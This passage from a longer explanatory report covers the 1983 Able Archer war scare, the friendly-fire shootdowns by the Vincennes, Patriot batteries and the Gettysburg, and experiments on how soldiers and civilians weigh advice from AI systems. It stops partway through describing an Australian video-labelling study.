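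The board called the Soviet response unprecedented for an exercise of this kind. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. According to Jones and colleagues, Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, significantly more than during earlier exercises. From 4 to 10 November the Warsaw Pact suspended all other military flights, probably, the board thought, to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.

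Some of these measures are more informative than others. An adversary curious about new procedures would be expected to fly extra intelligence flights. The pause in flying overlapped with the holiday for the Russian Revolution on 7 November, so American analysts did not at first find it strange. Moving nuclear weapons is harder to explain as curiosity or a holiday precaution, but it could have been part of a Soviet counter-exercise. American analysts first interpreted the Soviet response that way.

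### Perroots's recommendation

When Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces Europe, learned that Soviet air units had raised their alert, he had to advise whether American forces should do the same. He advised against it, and American readiness did not change.

He made this choice with little information. The United States did not learn the full extent of the Soviet alert until two weeks after the exercise ended, and nobody had told commanders in Europe that Soviet leaders might fear an American first strike. The board called his decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed".

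An American alert would have given RYAN's officers a real indicator of the kind they were looking for. Soviet commanders could have responded by raising their own readiness again, and each side would have seen the other's precautions as preparation for an attack. But restraint was also risky, because American aircraft would have been easier to destroy on the ground if the Soviet Union had been preparing to attack. Given what historians now know, Perroots was right not to raise the alert level, but he could not have known that at the time.

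As Leonard Perroots retired in January 1989, he wrote a letter asking what might have happened if American forces had begun a precautionary alert. He wrote that the Soviet 4th Air Army's alert had "included preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons", a detail that the National Security Archive highlighted in *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). Two senior CIA staff members replied that his concerns about Washington's support for commanders were legitimate. They wrote that, without better warning, another officer in his position might recommend an alert with "serious escalatory consequences".

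### How American analysts judged the alarm

The intelligence agencies did not address the possibility of a genuine Soviet war scare in a national estimate until May 1984. They wrote that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict", and repeated the judgement in August. They thought Soviet talk of war was mainly propaganda against the new missiles in Europe.

This was a reasonable hypothesis, because the Soviet Union was campaigning hard against those missiles. The board objected to the analysts' certainty. They admitted that they knew little about how Soviet leaders made decisions and had not studied in detail how those leaders might have seen NATO's exercises. They also seem to have assumed that Soviet units they had no information about had not raised their readiness. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that the Soviets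 could fear an American attack because he knew the idea was preposterous, but the Soviets did not have his knowledge of American intentions.

The board proposed that analysts describe each serious explanation and give it two weights: how likely it is, and how much harm would follow from rejecting it if it were true. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that Soviet fear is genuine, and that wrongly dismissing it would do 50 times as much harm as wrongly believing it. If wrongly believing it does 1 unit of harm, the expected harm is 0.2 × 50 = 10 from dismissing the fear and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 from taking it seriously. The analyst can therefore advise commanders to avoid provocative moves while still thinking that propaganda is the more likely explanation.

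The result depends on the harm ratio, which is a guess. Some American officials suspected that Britain was using the scare to delay the missile deployments, and anyone who feared this would have judged it more harmful to believe the warnings. But avoiding a provocative exercise does much less harm than cancelling a missile programme, so the method is still useful for the smaller decisions.

### The case for serious danger

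Nate Jones of the National Security Archive argues that Soviet forces were preparing for a real attack. He relies mainly on the 1990 report, which drew on hundreds of documents and interviews with more than 75 American and British officials. The board had "little doubt" that Able Archer had genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought some of their forces appeared to be preparing to preempt or counterattack a NATO strike.

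Much of the evidence concerns the actions of Soviet forces, which are harder to fake than speeches. In June 1984, CIA director William Casey made a similar point to Reagan about broader Soviet preparations, such as longer military service and the end of army help with the harvest. He thought these measures were too burdensome to be mere bluster.

A confidential Soviet article from February 1984, which the National Security Archive also cites, said that NATO's 1983 exercises were hard to distinguish from preparations for large-scale aggression. Its readers were Soviet officers, so it was not propaganda for the West. But military writers have professional reasons to stress an enemy's strength, and the article does not show that anyone expected an attack during Able Archer.

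The board stated its conclusion more cautiously than some of its readers have. It wrote that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" and said it was difficult to gauge how deep this concern was.

### The case against a war scare

Miles uses East German, Czechoslovak and Soviet records, along with interviews and memoirs. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, met on 15 and 24 November and spent most of its time on domestic matters. It had held an emergency meeting in September after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, so it met in a crisis even when Andropov was too ill to attend. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a Politburo member, said Able Archer never came to his attention in the Politburo.

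Several senior officers also denied having expected an attack. One of them, Geli Batenin of the General Staff, said the Soviets monitored NATO's nuclear-release communications and believed they would recognise a real order. Miles adds that in September the General Staff had quickly accepted Petrov's judgement that the satellite alarm was false, which would be odd if its officers thought an attack was near.

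Miles's most striking argument is that the Warsaw Pact alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise moved on to the use of nuclear weapons, when anyone who feared a hidden attack would have kept forces ready. The alert may have continued past that date, though. The board reported that the flight suspension had lasted nearly a week before observers noticed fully armed MiG-23 fighters on alert in East Germany. If the suspension began on 4 November, observers saw the fighters on about the 10th.

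Gordievsky's most dramatic claim, that the KGB sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November reporting an alert at American bases, has the weakest support. No copy has turned up, and KGB officers who were then in Washington did not remember such a telegram. Four of the main published accounts of a near-war are versions of his testimony, so they count as one source.

Miles's evidence also has limits. His interviews took place years later, and retired generals had little reason to admit to panic. East German records show what an ally knew, not necessarily what Soviet air commanders feared. After the release of Perroots's letter, Miles (2021) still defended the sceptical view in *The Mythical War Scare of 1983*.

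The two sides of the debate are partly describing different people. There is good evidence that some Soviet air units took unusual precautions, possibly including nuclear ones, but little that the Politburo expected an attack or considered striking first, and its minutes are strong evidence against both. The danger was probably smaller than "the brink of nuclear war" suggests, but it did not depend on the Politburo being afraid. Local NATO and Soviet commanders could have raised their alerts in response to each other before their governments understood what was happening.

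### What remains secret

Most of the intercepted communications in the 1990 report remain classified, as do several Soviet actions during the exercise. The readable fragments mention a 30-minute readiness time and priority targets, so some of the classified passages probably concern nuclear preparations. When Jones and colleagues wrote in 2015, all but the first page of a British intelligence report, *The Detection of Soviet Preparations for War Against NATO*, was still secret.

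The State Department printed Perroots's letter in an official history in 2021 but later removed 15 pages on Able Archer from the volume without public notice. It cited court rulings that allowed the CIA to withhold the original letter. The National Security Archive republished the missing pages in November 2025.

The gap on the Soviet side is larger because researchers have never had general access to the KGB's archives. If Gordievsky remembered the telegram correctly, a copy would be there.

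## Air-defence crews who fired on the wrong aircraft, 1988, 2003 and 2024

The crew of a warship or an air-defence battery may have a minute or two between noticing an aircraft and the last moment a missile could stop it, whereas commanders during Able Archer had days to work out what the other side was doing. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In 2003 US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down another F/A-18, whose crew ejected in time.

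All these crews used identification friend or foe (IFF). The ship or battery sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with its own code. A correct military reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. No reply is harder to interpret, because neither a hostile missile nor a friendly jet with a broken transponder will answer.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

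The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that links a ship's radar, displays and missiles. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry into the shootdown. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his report and comments by General George Crist, head of US Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team had the ship's data tapes, which recorded second by second what Aegis tracked and which buttons the operators pressed.

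| Time (GMT) | What the sensors recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | Iran Air Flight 655 leaves Bandar Abbas; the radar detects it 47 nautical miles away | Begins tracking it |
| 06:49–06:50 | The aircraft climbs towards the ship | Sends radio warnings; an operator sees a military code and reports an F-14 fighter |
| 06:51 | 28 miles away | Captain Will Rogers tells headquarters that he will fire at 20 miles unless the F-14 turns away |
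| 06:52 | 20 miles away, then climbing through 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire; the warnings continue |
| 06:53 | 15 to 16 miles away, still climbing | An operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 06:54 | 8 miles away at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Rogers orders two missiles fired |

Rogers learned of the aircraft about four minutes before he decided to fire, and Crist put Rogers's real decision time at less than a minute. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats, which had shot at the ship's helicopter. The Vincennes was firing on them when the airliner took off. One of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and relied on his senior air-defence officer to tell him about the aircraft.

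The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence had warned of one over the Fourth of July weekend. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and an Iranian patrol plane to the west was well placed to guide an attacker. The airliner was also 27 minutes late, so it matched no scheduled departure.

The crew had good reason to expect trouble from Iran, but much less reason to expect an F-14 to attack the ship. Ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. Iranian fighters had rarely attacked ships since August 1986, and American intelligence had no record of an F-14 bombing one.

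### A military code, probably from another aircraft

Airliners and military aircraft both reply to IFF signals in Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. Flight 655 sent a Mode III code, the only code the ship's main radar system recorded from it. But about three minutes into the flight, an operator at a separate IFF console saw the Mode II code 1100, which American intelligence had linked to Iranian F-14s, and announced an F-14.

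The console picked up replies only from a chosen distance. The operator had set it to the area around Bandar Abbas and had to change the setting by hand to follow an aircraft away from there. The weather that morning was also carrying radio signals unusually far along the sea surface, an effect called ducting. The code may therefore have come from a military aircraft on the ground at the airfield. Investigators could not confirm this, but it would explain why the signal soon vanished and never came back.

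A second check, with the console set to the airliner's actual distance, would probably have shown only the Mode III code. Crowe thought this would have changed little, because an attacker could use Mode III or no code at all. He was right that it would not have proved the aircraft civilian, but it would have removed the most specific evidence for an F-14. The F-14 identification influenced the decisions that followed. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room questioned the F-14 report. Headquarters agreed to Rogers's plan to fire after he told them he was facing an F-14, so their agreement was not an independent check.

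The radio warnings did not settle the question either. The crew sent some on a military frequency, and the airliner did not answer those sent on the international distress frequency. Crowe called the pilot negligent for not answering. But responding also carried some risk. A month earlier, a British Airways flight had turned as an American ship instructed and nearly collided with another civilian aircraft.

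### A climbing aircraft reported as descending

When the airliner was less than about 15 miles away, the petty officer who coordinated information on air tracks began calling out that it was descending and gaining speed. He said it was losing 1,000 feet per mile, and by the end he was shouting. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after he first reported a descent. Crist concluded that he could not have been reading from his console, which would have shown the altitude rising.

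Because the crew's memories differed so much from the tapes, Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist for help. They pointed to fatigue, stress and the tension of combat, and suggested that "scenario fulfillment" might apply. The petty officer had no doubt that an F-14 was heading for the ship and ignoring its warnings, and a descent fits an attack better than a climb does. In that state of mind, the specialists wrote, "the mind may reject incongruent data" and perceive things that fit together.

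Three other people on watch supported the report of a descent, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached this belief independently. The specialists' explanation is plausible, but they could not test it. They arrived after the formal hearings had ended, when everyone already knew the outcome of the error.

Later analysts have suggested a more ordinary cause, that the crew read another aircraft's altitude. Ships share radar tracks over a data link, and the airliner's track number changed during the flight. The old number then passed to a distant aircraft that was descending, so anyone who typed it in would have seen a falling altitude. Crist's conclusion about the petty officer's console counts against this being the whole explanation. Both causes could have contributed, since a man who expected a dive would have had little reason to question a falling altitude.

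The senior air-defence officer told Rogers as a fact that the aircraft was descending. The large screens that the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time, but the correct altitude was available on the console in front of him. He relied instead on the people reporting to him and later said, "I had no reason to doubt them." The aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute, but reading the altitude would have taken a few seconds, so his workload and his trust in his team explain the missed check better than a lack of time does.

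Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal in Rogers's decision to fire. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, because an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Both men defended Rogers's decision given the information he had. Crist's argument about the altitude report is stronger. Rogers had held fire at 20 miles because the ship was detecting no electronic signals that confirmed the aircraft was an attacker, so he was still weighing the evidence. A report of a climb would have given him another reason to wait.

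The error also reached headquarters and the public. The crew's first report to headquarters contradicted the tapes on whether the aircraft was climbing. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft had been diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and outside its air corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

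Aegis correctly recorded the aircraft's position, speed, altitude and IFF code. The crew supplied the identity, first "unidentified assumed hostile" and then F-14. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. Some later authors say that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew ignored it, but the inquiry does not support this.

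The sensor data contained evidence of an airliner, including a steady climb inside a civilian air corridor, but someone still had to put that evidence together. If Aegis had displayed the word "civilian" and the crew had rejected it, the lesson would be to trust the machine more. But nothing in the inquiry shows that anyone read the correct altitude and rejected it because it came from a computer. In their study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues come close to blaming distrust of the machine when they use Aegis as an example of harm from a bias against automation. The air-defence officer's account partly supports them, because he said he had reacted to people he knew and that the data had meant nothing to him.

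Blaming only the crew is also too simple. When the first findings leaked, Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that the operators, not Aegis, were at fault. But Crowe, who had seen a reconstruction on a model of the ship's displays, thought a captain should not have to switch between screens to find vital information. He recommended showing on the main screen whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

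### The Tornado and a one-minute decision

Patriot is a US Army system that protects troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Unlike that of Aegis in 1988, its computer classifies objects by their flight path and other features. The crew can approve each launch or let the system fire automatically.

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a few days into the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Patriot computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an IFF signal and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

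The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the crew had followed their rules, and mostly criticised the arrangements they worked under. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was very broad because programmers had based it on weapons worldwide rather than on those Iraq was known to have. The Army had trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms. The board also thought that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's path was about to change.

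The battery was working largely on its own because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had to reach their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft returning to base. The Tornado's IFF had probably lost power without warning the aircrew.

A crew that assumes its IFF equipment works can be far too sure that a silent target is a missile. Suppose, using invented figures, that a Patriot crew considers a missile and a friendly jet equally likely, and that friendly jets reply 98% of the time when all the equipment is working. A missile never replies. Silence then makes a missile 50 times as likely as a friendly jet, a probability of about 98%. If there is an even chance that some part of the IFF equipment has failed, the same silence raises the probability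 of a missile only to about 66%.

### The F/A-18 and automatic operation

Ten days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery fired on an F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile. Ballistic missiles are so fast that a crew has very little time to question such a report.

*Army of None* (2018), by Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on autonomous weapons, describes the incident in detail. In Scharre's account, the missile on the screen did not exist, and a commander who wanted the battery to be prepared ordered it to make its launchers ready. Because the system was in automatic mode, this allowed it to fire. The commander did not realise that the order would also remove the last human decision. Human approval is a weak safeguard when the person giving it does not know what the system will do next.

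In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its Patriot study. The board described the system's operation as largely automatic and found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This suited the heavy missile attacks that Patriot's designers expected. In Iraq, however, the batteries faced nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board also found that IFF had performed very poorly and that air-defence units shared too little information.

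Those figures give a rough base rate. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a ballistic missile, it would have given about four false warnings in addition to those for the nine real missiles, so nearly a third of its missile warnings would have been wrong. Software that works well when there are many enemy missiles can be dangerous when almost everything in the sky is friendly. The base rate for anti-radiation missiles was even lower, because aircraft usually launch them and the Iraqi air force was not flying.

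### Army and Navy doctrine

Kahn and colleagues compare the two services to show that organisations can use similar technology in very different ways. They describe Patriot's organisation as biased towards the system and Aegis's as biased towards the human. The Patriot crews made an error of commission by acting on the machine's wrong classification.

There were good reasons for the difference. If a Patriot crew waited for a second opinion on a ballistic missile, the people it was protecting might be killed. Warships often operate near airliners and merchant vessels, and their captains have traditionally decided whether to fire. Captains can also let Aegis fire automatically under rules they set in advance, which is useful against missiles too fast for people to handle.

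The Navy's approach has its own weakness, which the Vincennes exposed. Rogers used "command by negation", in which subordinates go ahead unless the captain objects. He trusted the summary of his best air-defence officer, who in turn trusted the petty officer's report. Rogers had moved this officer to his side from the post that normally coordinated air defence, and a less experienced officer had filled it. Crist thought this had in effect removed a second check. The Navy had avoided uncritical trust in a computer's classification, but the captain was still relying on a single unverified report.

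The cases show that the two services needed different remedies. A Patriot crew needed better reasons to doubt a label on the screen, and the officers of the Vincennes needed to check the screen before believing a colleague. Counting shootdowns would not show which approach is safer, because the services faced different threats and different amounts of friendly traffic.

### The Gettysburg on the night of 21–22 December 2024

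The Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, had tried to hit Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. The timeline below mostly follows Seck's article *Five minutes of chaos*, which is based on a redacted 152-page investigation the Navy released in December 2025.

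| Time (GMT, 21 December) | What was happening | What the crew knew or believed |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | The Truman's aircraft take off to strike Yemen | The Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes |
| 18:00 to just after 21:00 | Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, is down | |
| During the evening | Houthi drones and missiles arrive sooner than expected; some strike aircraft receive new orders to defend the ships | The cruiser's captain is surprised by the new orders |
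| Before 23:25 | The jets return to the carrier | The crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed, and labels two jets "unknown" |
| 23:25–23:26 | The Gettysburg fires two missiles | The crew believes it is firing at anti-ship cruise missiles |
| Until about 23:30 | A voice on the radio has called "Stop shooting at us" | The battle watch captain gives no order to hold fire |

The first missile destroyed an F/A-18 that had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's two crew members watched the missile climb and thought it was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet, whose pilot had switched on the afterburners and had a hand on the ejection handle, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser's crew also targeted a third friendly aircraft but did not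 fire.

Several sources of information were degraded at once. The ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes showing old data or failing to match replies to radar tracks. It was not working that night, and the people on watch did not know. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the watch was changing over, that a landing helicopter had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage, and that a radar plane overhead also had a fault. The article also says that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with these faults.

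It is less clear how often the equipment failed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) gives a second-hand figure of 11 breakdowns a day in the ship's identification systems. If that is roughly right, a six-hour watch would usually have included two or three failures, and it would have been sensible to ask at every change of watch whether IFF was working.

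Investigators found an "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working properly. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they criticised people throughout the chain of command for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. The automation bias here was partly a matter of treating missing data as information. The jets did not appear as friendly, so the crew concluded that they were hostile.

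The crew had good reason to expect an attack, since the ships had spent hours that night defending themselves against missiles and drones. Its belief that every friendly aircraft had landed had much less support and contributed more to the mistake. If no friendly aircraft are in the air, an unknown object approaching the carrier is almost certainly an enemy. Even a perfect understanding of the IFF faults would not have helped much while the crew held that belief. The crew could have checked it by asking the carrier how many aircraft were still due back.

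Business Insider reports that investigators thought fatigue might have played a role, though it is hard to say how large. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, they cited "physiological and psychological factors" that might have reduced the crew's understanding, but also found that people across the group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". They judged the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". Crowe had reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Rogers in 1988.

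### Nearly five minutes without an order

The first warning from outside the cruiser came at 23:25, when the strike group's legal officer noticed the blue symbols for friendly forces on what others had identified as a cruise missile. Word of a possible friendly-fire incident spread over the next few minutes, but Seck writes that the battle watch captain did not tell the Gettysburg to break off the engagement or cease fire for almost five minutes.

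An immediate order might have been too late for the first jet. It might have prevented the second launch, which came within about a minute, and it would have removed the danger to the third aircraft. Investigators thought the admiral in charge of the group should have stepped in to stop the second shot.

Holding fire also carried a risk, because real missiles had been arriving that evening. But the call "Stop shooting at us" was better evidence than the label on the cruiser's screen, because it was unlikely to come from an enemy and did not depend on the faulty IFF. An officer who was still unsure could have halted fire on the disputed tracks alone while the ships kept defending themselves against others. TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

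U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion in the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the other ships, and a shortage of supply ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. People who rarely work together may find it harder to tell whether a strange decision is a mistake or a response to something they cannot see.

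### Changes since the shootdowns

After the loss of Flight 655, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays on Aegis cruisers and psychological testing for their operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. Crowe also wanted senior air-defence officers to confirm important reports, such as a loss of altitude, especially when the captain was about to fire. This addressed the failure directly, since a look at the altitude reading would have exposed the error. The Navy later paid for a research programme on tactical decisions under stress.

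The Defense Science Board recommended giving Patriot operators more control, which required new software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the response to the shootdowns, argued in 2017 that training still fell short because routine drills did not give crews enough expertise to recognise when the system might be wrong. Without that expertise, a human who must approve a launch may do little more than confirm the computer's choice.

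Since the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and has started 15 training initiatives. Officials told TWZ that the IFF problem also affected other ships, so the repairs may protect many other crews. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, wrote that he had failed to assess the combined risk from the group's poor equipment and limited practice. Such an assessment might have kept the Gettysburg out of its role until its IFF was repaired.

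It is hard to show that any of this has worked. The Gettysburg's crew made a serious identification error on an Aegis ship 36 years after the Vincennes, but the failures were different enough that the case offers little evidence about whether the changes of 1988 helped. The absence of a new shootdown would not be strong evidence either. Suppose that crews wrongly fire on a friendly aircraft once in every 200 engagements, and that new training halves this rate. The chance of no errors in the next 200 engagements would be about 37% without the training and 61% with it, so a clean record would be unsurprising in either case.

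Simulators could provide better evidence much sooner. Instructors could give crews a broken IFF, a wrong label or a false report of a descent, and compare how many crews catch the error before and after new training. The tests would also have to simulate enemy attacks, because a crew that never fires would pass every friendly-fire test but lose the ship in an attack. The Navy's public statements on the 15 initiatives list what it has introduced but give no such results. When reporters asked in December 2025 what the service had learned, a senior official said he could not say "with full confidence" that it had addressed everything that could happen.

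## Experiments on people who receive advice from a machine

Researchers can give hundreds of people the same wrong advice in an experiment and count how many follow it, whereas an inquiry into a shootdown can examine only one crew on one day. They can also tell some participants that the advice comes from a computer and others that it comes from a person, which separates distrust of machines from distrust of advice in general. Several teams have run such experiments with soldiers and officer cadets, with conflicting results on whether people trust machines too much or too little.

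### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, among them China, Russia and the United States. Participants looked at a picture of an aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. The shape of the wings and tail determined the correct answer.

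After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. After each answer, an AI algorithm or a human analyst recommended an answer, and the participant could keep the first one or switch. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described its source as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. In about one round in nine, the participant received no recommendation.

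Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most. They reasoned that novices are wary of a new technology, that a little knowledge makes people overconfident, and that people who know more understand where a system can fail. The results fitted this pattern. As participants' overall background in AI rose from the lowest level to the highest, the estimated chance that they would switch after AI advice rose from 20% to 25%, then fell to 16%. For familiarity with AI alone, it rose from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

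This curve is the main evidence that automation bias peaks at modest knowledge of AI, but it measures all switching, including switches from a wrong answer to a right one. An additional analysis by Horowitz and Kahn separates switches that corrected an error from those that introduced one. Among people who had done badly in practice, corrections rose from about half of these switches to nearly 70% as AI background increased. This is better evidence than the curve itself that knowledge of AI helps people use it well.

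The 25% switching rate also understates how often participants switched when the advice contradicted them. There were only two possible answers, so if the advice was right in half the rounds, it contradicted participants in half of them, regardless of their skill. If participants switched only when contradicted, they did so in about half of those rounds.

Some of this reliance was reasonable. People who got every practice round wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with a perfect score. When the source was described as still in testing and training, people switched more often for an algorithm than for a human analyst, but when it was described as extensively tested and trained, they switched more often for the human.

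### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets switched less often and followed wrong advice less often, although the paper contains two sets of figures for each measure.

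| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Switched after advice, from the summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Switched after advice, from the main text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with wrong AI advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The paper does not explain why the switching rates in its tables are about twice those in its text. The lower figures may come from a narrower selection of rounds or switches, but that is a guess. The comparison between the groups hardly depends on which set of figures is used, since the cadets switched roughly 60% as often as the public in both.

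The figures for wrong advice are easier to reconcile. The researchers looked only at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The lower pair appears to count every such round with AI advice, including rounds in which the advice was right. The higher pair comes from a statistical model that covers only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between participants. The higher pair is more useful because it estimates how often people follow a machine when it is wrong. The public did so nearly one time in five, and the cadets about one time in twelve.

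The difference between the groups is probably real, although it is based on only 20 errors by cadets. The 95% confidence interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

The evidence on algorithm aversion is much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report aversion rates of about 45% for the public and 44% for the cadets, and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice. The public's figure is 718 of 1,592 rounds. If the AI was right in half of those rounds (796), people failed to follow correct advice 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. The count probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it, in which case the 45% does not measure how often people distrusted the machine.

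Kahn and colleagues also argue that the cadets had better-calibrated trust. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when the source was described as extensively tested and trained and in 4.6% when it was not, and they hardly distinguished between AI and human advice. The public barely responded to the description. Relying more on well-tested sources makes sense with real equipment, where testing should be some guide to accuracy. It could not help the cadets in the experiment, because the researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of the description.

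It is unclear why the cadets did better. Kahn and colleagues suggest, without claiming proof, that military and AI training may have helped. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who cannot do a task have good reason to take advice. However, the cadets' advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. Participants' background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, which counts somewhat against AI education as the explanation. But this test looked for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a relationship that rises and then falls.

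The two samples were also tested three years apart, the public in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but the experiment measured willingness to trust a machine, which three years of using chatbots could easily have changed.

The cadets were volunteers from one course who earned a little extra credit, and no one's life depended on their answers. The experiment also measured only errors of commission, not errors of omission like those officials described after the strike at Minab.

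### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, found the opposite tendency in people closer to the real task. It appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. The abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in his blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a detailed replica of an AI targeting system that the military uses and tested how it affected combat decisions.

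Shereshevsky (2026) explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from an AI system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy harm to civilians, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

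The researchers call the gap algorithm aversion, but a lower approval rate is not necessarily worse. Someone who hesitates to bomb a crowded building on a machine's advice may be judging well, and the gap might equally reflect too much trust in the officers. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need cases where they knew which strikes were justified, as Horowitz and Kahn knew which aircraft were hostile.

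It is also unclear how the extra information closed the gap. Participants could have become more willing to approve the machine's strikes, or closer scrutiny could have made them less willing to approve the officers'. More approvals are an improvement only if the details help people recognise sound recommendations. The abstract reports "more thoughtful evaluations", which supports the view that they do. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, the second experiment added three items of source data to each scenario. If so, participants received part of the underlying evidence, which is more useful for checking a recommendation than a description of how the software works.

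These results are hard to reconcile with the quick approvals that Israeli officers described in Gaza. Another of Schneier's readers wondered whether the participants behaved differently because they knew that researchers were watching. The setting may matter more. In an experiment, each participant decides alone whether to trust the system, whereas in Gaza the army had reportedly already approved wide use of Lavender's lists. An officer who has doubts but is under pressure to clear a list may approve a name that the same person would question in a study. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

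### Labels on a video feed

A third result is that people may ignore the machine. In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to play the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, and could fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers added labels to some clips, like those of Athena AI, a commercial program that recognises objects in video, and left the others unlabelled. They made some of the labels incorrect.

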